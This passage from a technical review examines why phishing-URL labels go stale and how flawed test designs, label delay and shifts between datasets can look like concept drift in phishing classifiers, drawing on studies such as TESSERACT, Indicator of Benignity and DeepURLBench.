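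Scanners were less consistent about the type of attack than about whether an address was malicious. Sophos switched one address's label between "malware" and "phishing" every day before settling on "phishing". Among scanners that gave an address several attack types, 47% never settled on one. Only 45% of the attack types that scanners assigned to confirmed phishing addresses were "phishing". A developer who collects addresses labeled "phishing" on a single day would therefore miss some real phishing and could pick up malware sites.

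A simple majority vote among scanners identified phishing with 81.7% accuracy. Choo and colleagues raised this to 97.5% with a classifier based on which scanners tend to agree and on features of the address, server and registration. The classifier separates phishing from malware only among addresses already known to be malicious.

A scanner can also be correct to change its verdict. A perfect scanner that checked the bakery's login page every day in April would label it phishing on 13 days and harmless on 17, for a binary certainty of 0.43. A scanner that kept labeling the page phishing after the repair would score 1. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite an address that Fortinet and Webroot kept flagging after the site no longer existed.

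Checking by hand is slow and often inconclusive. Experts tried to label 3,800 addresses but succeeded with only 773, because the others lacked clear evidence or the experts disagreed. They called an address harmless only if it showed no malicious signs and had been in operation for at least three months. This rule keeps undetected new phishing out of the harmless group, but it also excludes new harmless sites such as the clinic's, which could not have qualified until June.

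### Repair and repeat compromise

A correct warning label on a hacked site can shorten the time it stays correct, because the warning often leads to the site's repair. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of more than 600 owners of hacked sites. Nearly half learned of the break-in from a browser warning, and only 6% found it through their own monitoring.

Li and colleagues followed 760,935 break-ins that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. The attackers had used the sites to spread malware or manipulate search results, so repair times may differ for phishing. Owners had fixed 59.5% of the cases by the end of the study, and the median duration was two months. According to SecurityWeek, 6.6% were clean within a day, 27.9% within two weeks and 41.2% within a month. Sites not yet clean at the end of the study had been infected for a median of four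 months.

Google's *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites* reports that 75% of owners who received an email through Google's service for site owners secured their pages, compared with 54% after browser warnings and 43% after search warnings. Owners had to register for the service in advance, so greater attentiveness among those who received emails may explain some of the gap.

Google's flag could also outlast the problem, because Safe Browsing waited 14 days before automatically rescanning a flagged site. A site repaired the day after a scan could stay flagged for almost two more weeks unless its owner asked for an earlier review. About 80% of owners who asked passed on their first attempt, and the rest spent a median of one more week cleaning up.

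About 12% of the repaired sites were hacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the attacker's pages without fixing the weakness that let the attacker in. If a developer relabelled 1,000 repaired sites as harmless, about 120 of those labels would become wrong within a month. The bakery's login page should lose its phishing label on 14 April, but the site would still need closer monitoring than one with no recent break-in.

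### False positives that were once correct

The largest study of complaints about wrong verdicts is *Indicator of Benignity*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026). They examined 123,491 reports that a security company's customers made between 2019 and 2024. They do not name the company, but they thank staff at Palo Alto Networks for building the detectors. More than 65,000 organisations use the company's verdicts in their firewalls. When a firewall blocks a domain that a customer believes is harmless, the customer can ask the company to review it.

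The company's reviewers accepted 121,073 of the reports, or just over 98%. (A breakdown elsewhere in the paper implies 118,783, or 96%.) They accepted a report if they found evidence of a legitimate use and no reliable evidence that the domain was still malicious. An accepted report therefore means that the domain was harmless when they reviewed it, but the original verdict may still have been correct.

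This distinction affects many of the reports. Detectors of malicious websites accounted for 86,401 of the accepted reports, and most of the domains belonged to small businesses. Liu and colleagues found that many of these sites had been hacked when the company detected them but were clean by the time a customer complained. The original labels were correct, like the bakery's on 12 March, and became false positives only once the sites were clean.

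The paper gives no count of reports of this kind. In 2,390 accepted reports, the customer mentioned that someone had removed malware from the site, and in another 49 the customer said the detection was old. These are about 2% of the accepted reports. The true share is probably higher, because about 38% of all reports had no comment and a customer complaining about a supplier's website may not have known about a break-in. The company did not keep its reviewers' reasons, so nobody can separate the labels that were wrong from the start from those that went out of date.

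About 10% of the customer complaints came within a week of detection, 23% within 30 days and half within 120 days. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend running a detector for more than four months before judging its false positives. But a longer trial gives owners more time to repair hacked sites, so its count of false positives will include more verdicts that were correct when made.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide to how often a detector is wrong. The website detectors flagged about 260,000 domains a day and drew 87,596 reports over six years, or roughly one report for every 6,500 detections. The company's customers probably never visited most of those domains, and a customer who noticed a mistake could unblock the domain locally without reporting it.

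Lists of popular sites would have prevented only some of the complaints. Liu and colleagues combined four lists and counted a registered domain as covered if it had appeared on any of them at any point during the study. Even by this generous standard, the lists covered only about 38% of the reported domains. One reason is that the company already exempted domains that stayed among the million most popular, so the remaining mistakes mostly affected smaller sites. About half of the reported domains ranked below the top five million in data from Chrome users. Extending the exemptions that far would protect more small businesses but would also let through many more malicious domains.

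### Searching for evidence that a site is legitimate

The company's search tools found web pages that might vouch for the domain in about 55% of the accepted reports. Liu and colleagues call a page an indicator of benignity if it links a domain to a legitimate organisation or app. They built a system, IOBHunter, that looks for such pages automatically after a detector has flagged a domain:

1. It searches the web for the flagged name and, if the same owner controls both, its registered domain.
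2. A language model reads the results and keeps pages that connect the name to a legitimate organisation or app. It rejects pages that any member of the public could have written, such as social media posts.
3. If one of the remaining pages is on a government website, the system accepts it as trusted evidence. Otherwise it searches for evidence about the site that published the page, for up to three rounds by default.
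4. If it finds trusted evidence, a final check looks for solid signs of malicious activity. A domain with such signs is classed as compromised, and one without them as a false positive.

In one real case, two business directories listed a food company's domain. A California government website confirmed that one directory was a real business, and the United States financial regulator's website confirmed the other, so IOBHunter accepted the domain as legitimate. But a government page can confirm a directory without confirming any of the companies in it, so an attacker who got a fake company into the directory might also get its domain accepted.

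IOBHunter's published precision is 99.22% and its recall is 68.6%. The precision is not very informative, because the test contained 66,639 accepted reports and only 669 rejected ones, so a program that classified every domain as legitimate would have had a precision of 99.0%. IOBHunter classified 359 of the 669 rejected domains as legitimate, although 336 of these were legitimate sites that were still hacked, which the final check is meant to identify. The recall is more informative. The system missed nearly a third of the accepted domains, mainly because it does not treat social media as a trusted source, and much of the supporting evidence was there.

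In a two-month trial of IOBHunter in 2025, the company detected 15.1 million names on registered domains. It removed those that matched known attack campaigns and ran IOBHunter on the remaining 1,065,587.

| Result of the trial | Names |
|---|---|
| Checked by IOBHunter | 1,065,587 |
| Usable search results | 16,033 |
| Trusted evidence found | 6,571 |
| Confirmed false positives | 4,338 |
| Legitimate but compromised | 2,051 |
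| Wrong or invented evidence | 182 |

When IOBHunter found trusted evidence, it was right about the domain's owner 97% of the time. The 4,338 confirmed false positives exceed the roughly 3,300 complaints that customers would normally make in two months. But 2,051 of the domains with trusted evidence, nearly a third, were hacked, so unblocking every domain with such evidence would have exposed visitors to them.

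The system found nothing useful for 98.5% of the names. The clinic would probably be among them in its first week, before search engines and directories had listed it. Searching is also the main expense. At the $35 per 1,000 searches that Liu and colleagues report, one search for each name would cost about $37,000, or $8.60 for every false positive found.

Evidence of legitimacy can also go out of date. If the bakery let its domain lapse and an attacker registered it, business directories might keep listing it as the bakery's for years. Liu and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the registration record, which remain visible even when the owner's name is hidden. Honest buyers also take over domains that have old malicious verdicts. One customer complained about an entry from 2015, and the reviewers accepted every report that gave an outdated detection as the reason.

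### When waiting improves a label

Waiting is simpler with files than with web addresses, because a file's contents don't change between scans. Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, compared VirusTotal verdicts on two sets of 100 hand-checked apps. Typically 15 to 20 scanners flagged each malicious app in the older set, which they had had longer to examine, compared with an average of about seven in the newer set. Requiring half of all scanners to flag an app was less accurate on the newer set, because too few had flagged its malicious apps. Labeling an app malicious if even one scanner flagged it also did worse on the newer set, where one or two mistaken scanners could make a harmless app look malicious. Thresholds of 3 to 6 scanners worked best across both sets.

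Later verdicts on an app are usually better, provided that someone requests a new scan, since VirusTotal did not rescan apps automatically. But the contents of a web address can change while scanners are still updating their verdicts. By the fifth day, when the best scanners are most accurate, most phishing pages are already gone.

Developers can get around this by saving the page immediately and collecting the verdict later, but they then need to make sure the verdict applies to the saved page. The table shows what would happen with the bakery's login page if a developer took the verdict from the blocklist.

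| Page saved | Blocklist checked | Label stored | Is it correct for the saved page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 10 March | Harmless | No, the attack was not yet listed |
| 10 March | 15 March | Phishing | Yes |
| 9 March | 15 March | Phishing | No, this was the bakery's own page |
| 10 March | 10 June | Harmless | No, the blocklist had removed the entry |

Waiting five days corrects the label on the page saved on 10 March, but would make the label on the page saved a day earlier wrong. Waiting three months makes the label on the 10 March page wrong again. No fixed delay works for every copy, so the developer has to compare the saved page with the version that led to the verdict, or at least check that the page did not change in between. The developer should also record when the verdict arrived, because a fair test of how a classifier would have performed on 10 March cannot use information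 from 15 March.

Waiting helps with harmless labels too. If the clinic's site shows no sign of phishing for three months, the developer can be more confident that the copy saved in its first week was harmless. Replacing that copy with one saved in June would lose an example of a harmless week-old site, which most training sets lack.

### What a dated label would record

A label that can go out of date needs an expiry date, after which the software must check the address again. The right interval depends on how quickly phishing pages disappear. If they disappeared at a constant rate, a median lifetime of 5.46 hours would imply a mean of about 7.9 hours (5.46 / ln 2). Lee and colleagues report a mean of 54 hours, so pages that survive the first few hours tend to last much longer. Software could check a newly listed page every hour or so, and a page that has lasted a week perhaps once a day.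 A hacked site would need further checks after it is repaired, especially in the first month.

When a label expires, the verdict should become "unknown" until the next check. If it automatically became "harmless", the campaign that ran for 259 days would have been marked harmless at its first expiry date, while it was still running. A failed visit should not end the label, because some phishing pages come back online.

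The bakery's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Address | `orders.rosebakery.example/account/login` |
| Page examined | Copy saved on 12 March |
| Verdict | Phishing on a compromised domain |
| Evidence | A bank's login form on a domain the bank does not own |
| Verdict recorded | 12 March |
| Earliest known phishing copy | 10 March |
| Last confirmed | 13 April |
| Next check due | 14 April |
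| Reason for ending | Owner restored the original page on 14 April |

The last field would let a developer treat two kinds of delisting differently. If the blocklist had listed the bakery by mistake, the developer should relabel the saved page as harmless. But the break-in was real and the owner repaired it, so the copy from 12 March remains a correct example of phishing, and the page saved after the repair becomes a separate, harmless example. If the blocklist only deletes the entry on 9 June, the developer can't tell which correction to make.

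Dated labels would take more storage and many more visits, and a company might not want to publish evidence that helps attackers avoid detection. It could still publish each label's dates and the reason for ending it. This information would have shown how many of the 121,073 accepted complaints were about mistakes and how many were about sites repaired since they were labeled.

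## Do classifiers decay because phishing changes or because the tests were flawed?

Phishing classifiers usually score well on the data their developers collected and worse on data from later years. Changes in phishing and flawed tests both cause this drop, but most published phishing studies cannot show how much each contributes. Attackers change their methods, which causes concept drift. But many of the original scores were also too high, and many of the later tests used data from a different source, so the scores could have fallen even if phishing had stayed the same.

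### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Developers often test a classifier with a random split. They shuffle the labeled examples, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into k parts and test on each part in turn, training on the others each time.

Phishing pages are often near-copies of one another. If the 29 fake banking sites that Talampas traced to one kit were in a dataset, a random 80/20 split would put about 23 of them in the training set and six in the test set. The classifier could recognise the six by their resemblance to the 23. A deployed classifier would have had none of these sites to train on when the first one went online.

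Shuffling also mixes up the dates, so a classifier may be trained on pages from June and tested on pages from March. A random split can still show how well a classifier recognises other pages from the same period and sources, but it doesn't predict how well the classifier will do on next month's pages.

### Three rules for a fair test

Most of the work on fairer tests comes from research on malware, partly because large public collections of Android apps have dates. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules:

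1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use.
3. The share of malicious examples in the test must be close to the share in real use, which the team estimated at 10% for Android apps.

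They applied the rules to two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In ten-fold cross-validation with 10% malware, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the team trained them on 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

The third rule can matter more than the order of the dates. The team also trained MaMaDroid on data that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 score was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. The higher score means little, because labeling every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same test.

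To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods, then

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (f(k) + f(k+1))/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

If a classifier scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in four successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the AUT is the mean of those averages, 0.75. A classifier that scored 0.75 every month would have the same AUT, but a developer who retrains monthly would prefer the one that starts at 0.90, so the monthly scores are worth publishing too. In the Android test, a deep-learning classifier had the highest AUT over 24 months, 0.64, but DREBIN did better in the first few months.

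### Training only on labels known at the time

A test can follow all three rules and still use information from the future. If a developer trains on files from January but takes their labels from scans made in December, the classifier learns from verdicts that nobody had in January. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured how much this matters using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They retrained their classifier every week and tested it on the following week's submissions.

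To get final labels, the team had VirusTotal rescan most of the programs in early 2015, at least eight months after they first appeared, and labeled a program malicious if at least four scanners flagged it. They varied the labels the classifier could train on, but always graded it against these final labels.

| Test design | Malware caught at 0.5% false positives | Malware caught at 1% false positives |
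|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, final labels | 92% | 92% |
| Programs in date order, final labels | 91% | 92% |
| Date order, final labels available after one week | Not given | 84% |
| Date order, final labels available after four weeks | Not given | 80% |
| Date order, only labels known at the time | 72% | 76% |

In Miller and colleagues' experiment, using later labels inflated the detection rate by 19 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while ignoring the order of the programs added only one more point. Date order made a very large difference in Pendlebury and colleagues' TESSERACT experiment, probably because the gap between training and testing was longer. They trained their classifiers once and tested them for two years, whereas Miller and colleagues' classifier was never more than about a week out of date.

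The 19 points may not apply to phishing. Among programs that VirusTotal had scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scan, and only 0.25% lost that many. Later labels are therefore usually better for files, but a web address may host a different page by the time it is scanned again. Phishing also tends to be detected sooner than malware. In a study by Oest and colleagues, blocklists typically listed attacks within nine hours of the first victim, while *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites a finding that scanners took about 19 days to detect most malware in two collections.

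A fair phishing test would therefore use two sets of labels. Researchers would train the classifier on the verdicts available on the training date, then grade it against the best evidence they could later find about the saved pages.

### Recent work on label delay

Many malware studies still ignore the delay in labeling. *Machine Learning (In) Security* found that most rely on a single set of VirusTotal results. It also simulated a classifier that received each Android app's label a set number of days late. Software that detects drift and triggers an update greatly improved detection when there was no delay, but according to the paper, such methods need testing with realistic delays. *Towards more realistic evaluations*, by Botacin and Gomes, also identifies label delay as a reason malware classifiers do worse in use than in published tests.

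Alam and colleagues (2025) explain one cause of the delay. Analysts often run a suspicious program on an isolated machine to see what it does, but more programs arrive each day than these machines can handle, so queues build up. Until the real labels arrive, Alam and colleagues train the classifier on its own predictions, a method called pseudo-labeling that DroidEvolver also used. They expect this to work because malware usually changes gradually, but the fake login page on the bakery's site appeared overnight.

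Human reviewers can shorten the delay. In Miller and colleagues' test, simulated reviewers labeled a small number of programs that no scanner had flagged but that the classifier rated as suspicious. With ten reviews a day, detection rose from 72% to 77%, and with 80 it rose to 89%. Detection was still 82% when the reviewers caught only 90% of the malware they saw and mislabeled 5% of the harmless programs as malware.

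### Measured decay in phishing classifiers

Opara, Chen and Wei (2020), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a neural network called WebPhish on pages from two separate weeks. They collected 25,300 pages in November 2018 and 26,400 in January 2019. Both sets had ten legitimate pages for every phishing page. The table shows the accuracy of several models and of a program that always answers "legitimate".

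| Model | November pages | January pages, before retraining | January pages, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebPhish, URL only | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| WebPhish, HTML only | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| WebPhish, URL and HTML | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Random forest with hand-chosen features | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Always "legitimate" | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

After two months, the URL model was less accurate than the program that never flags anything, but its published averages imply that it still caught roughly 60% of the phishing pages while wrongly flagging about 11% of the legitimate ones. The HTML model may have caught very little phishing, since its accuracy, precision and recall in January were all within about a percentage point of what the program that never flags anything would get.

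These figures come from different test designs, so the apparent drift and recovery may partly reflect how the models were tested. The November scores come from a random split of pages collected in one week, and the retrained models were also trained and tested on pages from a single month, January. Only the middle column gives scores for pages from a different time than the training data. A test on pages from late November would have shown how much accuracy the models lost as soon as they left the random split and how much they lost over the next two months.

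Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, cover a longer period. They use about 10,000 URLs from each of four datasets, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. They trained and cross-validated a separate random forest on each year's data. The models caught 86.3% of phishing in the 2016 data, 83.1% in the 2019 data and 78.4% in the 2021 data, but because each year had its own model, these figures don't show how a single model declines as it ages.

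The table lists the tests on later years. Its last column subtracts the false-positive rate from the detection rate, so a classifier that guessed at random would score about zero.

| Trained on | Tested on | Phishing caught | Harmless flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% | 75.5 |
| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% | 34.8 |
| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% | 32.5 |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 37.6 |
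| 2019 | 2019 | 83.1% | 14.2% | 68.9 |
| 2019 | 2021 | 75.9% | 21.5% | 54.4 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 68.1% | 19.7% | 48.4 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 78.4% | 16.9% | 61.5 |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 19.7% | 49.2 |

The model trained on 2016 data lost more than half its advantage over guessing when tested on 2019 data, but did no worse on 2024 data than on 2019 data. Steady drift would have caused a further decline. A sudden change in phishing between 2016 and 2019 or a difference in how the datasets were compiled could produce this pattern. The model trained on 2019 data declined further between 2021 and 2024, which fits steady drift better.

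Fernando and Komninos also tested random forests on three other public datasets, each covering one to three years, by training on the earlier part of each and testing on the later part. Detection rates were 93.9% to 96.5%, with false-positive rates of 3.0% to 6.1%. These datasets had different features, so the comparison is rough, but models tested on later data from the same dataset did far better than a model tested on another dataset two or three years newer. This suggests that much of the loss in the table came from changing datasets.

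### Larger datasets with dates

In *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification*, Schvartzman, Sarussi and colleagues (2025) present DeepURLBench, a dataset of 22.3 million URLs from 2020 to 2023. They trained their models on URLs that VirusTotal first recorded before September 2022 and tested them on later ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the models caught 78.0% to 83.5% of the malicious URLs, which included malware as well as phishing. When the team scored each month separately, all the models got worse over time.

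The order of the dates is sound, but the labels are less realistic. The team left out addresses first seen in the two months before collection, to give scanners time to recognise the malicious ones. A classifier in daily use could not wait that long. They also labelled an address benign only if none of the ten best scanners flagged it, and malicious only if at least two did. An address flagged by just one fell into neither class, so the test omits many of the disputed cases that a real classifier has to judge.

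Dalton and colleagues collected the PhreshPhish dataset with a single system from July 2024 to December 2025. They tested models on the latest 30% of the examples, excluding any page that closely resembled a training page. Most of the models had an average precision above 98%, although 46% of the test pages were phishing, which makes high precision easier to reach. They did not publish monthly scores or a random split for comparison, so the result cannot measure decay. It does show that models can do well on later pages when the same system collects all the data.

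Removing the near-copies makes the test harder than real use in one respect. Attackers keep using the same kits, so a deployed classifier will often be run on pages that resemble its training data, and catching them should count toward its score. A random split is unfair because the training data can include copies that appeared later than the test pages. A test in date order could keep the near-copies and report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar pages.

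Dalton and colleagues' work on label errors also suggests how bad data can look like drift. They estimated that finishing the cleaning of the worse of the two older datasets would have left only about 3,200 of its 27,280 phishing pages, compared with about 8,400 of 26,687 in the other. In the worse dataset, they rejected 12,715 pages labeled phishing and 5,018 labeled benign because of error titles. A classifier that treated all of these pages as phishing would match their labels about 72% of the time. This would raise its score in a random split, but it would lose that gain on live phishing pages even if attackers had changed nothing.

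### When two datasets disagree

The clearest evidence for the rival explanation comes from Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024), in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?*. They took two public datasets, of 88,647 and 19,431 URLs, and found 20 features in both, such as domain name length and the number of dots. They then trained the same algorithm in several ways.

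| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dataset | Larger dataset | 92% |
| Smaller dataset | Smaller dataset | 93% |
| Larger dataset | Smaller dataset | 51% |
| Smaller dataset | Larger dataset | 59% |
| Both | Both | 91% |

Half of the smaller dataset is phishing, so 51% accuracy is about what random guessing would get. On the larger dataset's test portion, 59% is worse than the 65% that always answering "benign" would score.

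Some features were associated with phishing in one dataset and legitimacy in the other. Short domain names were a sign of phishing in the larger dataset and of legitimacy in the smaller one. The feature recording whether Google had indexed the address also reversed. Attackers have no obvious reason to suddenly prefer pages that Google has indexed. One dataset may have used 1 for "indexed" and the other 1 for "not indexed", or the developers may have checked Google at different times. Mia and colleagues did not test these possibilities, but reversed coding alone could ruin a model's predictions.

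Training on both datasets raised accuracy to 91%, and Mia and colleagues recommend combining diverse datasets. However, the test data came from the same two collections, so the model may have learned only patterns specific to them. Testing it on a third dataset would show whether what it learned applies more generally.

The source of harmless examples can also reverse what a feature indicates. Opara and colleagues took legitimate pages from a list of popular domains and found that phishing URLs had longer paths relative to their host names. Dalton and colleagues took most of their legitimate pages from people's browsing. Half of their harmless URLs had paths of at least 29 characters, while half of the phishing URLs had a path of no more than one character, usually just the final slash. A model that learned from the first dataset to treat long paths as a sign of phishing would flag much of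 the ordinary browsing in the second. Phishing also changed in the six years between the datasets, with many attackers now using free hosting, so sampling probably explains only part of the difference.

A clearer case comes from malware research. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested malware classifiers on two widely used Android datasets and found striking differences in performance. Drift over time cannot explain these differences because both datasets cover the same period.

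This doesn't mean drift is a measurement error. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) studied domain names that malware generates automatically to contact its operators. They trained models on data from each year from 2017 onwards and tested them on every later year up to 2025, with equal numbers of harmless and malicious names in each training set. The models missed more and more malicious names as new varieties appeared, and even models trained on 2023 data got much worse within a year or two.

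The same study found rising false positives, which could reflect new trends in legitimate domain names. But the harmless names came from the Alexa and Tranco rankings, and Alexa closed in 2022. The number of harmless names collected fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 4.7 million in 2023 and 1.9 million in 2024. Some of the extra false positives may therefore come from the change in sources. SpecularNet's lower score in January 2026 is uncertain for the same reason.

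### How late lookups give away the label

Registration data can cause a subtler error. Suppose a developer has 1,000 phishing domains and 1,000 harmless ones, and registries provide no record for 100 of each while the sites are live. A missing record then doesn't help distinguish phishing sites from harmless ones.

The developer waits a year before looking up the records. By then, registries have deleted another 500 of the phishing domains and another 20 of the harmless ones. The phishing domains were deleted because registrars removed them or attackers let them lapse. Of the 720 domains without a record, 600 are phishing. A rule that flags every domain without a record now appears to catch 60% of phishing domains and flag 12% of harmless ones. On live sites, it would catch 10% of phishing and flag 10% of harmless sites, no better than chance.

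Sorting the examples by date doesn't solve the problem if the developer also looks up the test domains late. The error becomes visible only when someone uses the classifier on live sites and its accuracy drops sharply. The developer may then blame drift, although the classifier never worked on live sites.

A late lookup can also give the wrong age. A phishing domain that was three days old during the attack will look more than a year old if the developer looks it up a year later and counts its age up to that day. If the developer instead counts up to the day of the attack, the age will be negative for any domain that someone else has since registered, because its new creation date falls after the attack. Negative ages would occur almost only among phishing domains, so they too would reveal the label.

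Such a classifier would be most likely to miss phishing pages on hacked sites. Suppose someone breaks into a bakery's site and adds a fake login page. The bakery still owns its domain a year later, so the domain's record is complete, and the classifier would treat this as a sign that the login page was harmless.

DeepURLBench may have a similar problem with DNS data. When a domain did not respond, Schvartzman and colleagues filled in a default value. If they made the lookups when they collected the dataset, every URL was already at least two months old, and many phishing domains would have stopped working. The default value would then partly reveal the label. Adding DNS features raised the share of malicious URLs that one model caught from 79.0% to 83.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, and some of that gain could come from dead domains.

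Developers can avoid the problem by saving registration and DNS records when they save the page, as Çolhak and colleagues did. Otherwise, they can use an archive of old records or leave the feature out.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

Researchers could measure both causes by running two independent collection systems, A and B, side by side for at least two years. Each would keep its own sources and software unchanged and save every page with its registration and DNS records on the day of the visit. The researchers would train a classifier on the first six months of A's data, using only labels known by the end of that period, and test it in four ways without changing it. The detection rates in the table are invented.

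| Test data | What has changed since training | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|
| A, the following month | Almost nothing | 90% |
| A, two years later | Time | 82% |
| B, the following month | Collection method | 65% |
| B, two years later | Both | 57% |

Of the 33-percentage-point fall in this example, two years of drift caused eight points and the change of collection method caused 25. Someone with only the first and last rows might attribute the whole fall to drift. The researchers would also compare false positives, since a classifier can catch more phishing by flagging more pages. They could then repeat the first test with a random split and with final labels, to see how much each would have inflated the 90%.

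They would also need to report errors separately by domain age and by who controls the domain. Otherwise a change in the mix of attacks could look like a change in the classifier. The classifier in the earlier example catches 98% of phishing on attackers' own domains and 66% on hacked ones. If the share of attackers' own domains rose from 64% to 80%, as it did in Interisle's data, the overall detection rate would rise from 86% to 92%, even though the classifier had not improved on either kind of domain. If the share then fell back to 64%, the classifier would appear to decay.

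The categories for phishing pages would be attackers' own domains, compromised domains and shared hosting, each divided into domains up to 30 days old, 31 days to a year old, and more than a year old. Harmless pages would need the same age groups. If false positives on new sites like the clinic's were high in B's data but not in A's from the same month, the cause would be sampling. If they rose steadily in both, new businesses would probably have started building different kinds of websites.

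Only about 1,500 harmless sites under 30 days old would be needed to estimate a 1% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005²). About 345 phishing pages on hacked old domains would be enough to estimate a 66% detection rate to within five points. Finding and checking those pages would take more work than training the classifier, and the researchers would have to repeat it for each period they compared.

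Researchers could already run part of the experiment with PhreshPhish, which covers 17 months with one collection system. They could train on the first six months and publish the errors for each month after that. The dataset has no registration data, so grouping those errors by domain age would require registration records from the time of each attack. Looking up the domains today would again leave some records missing.
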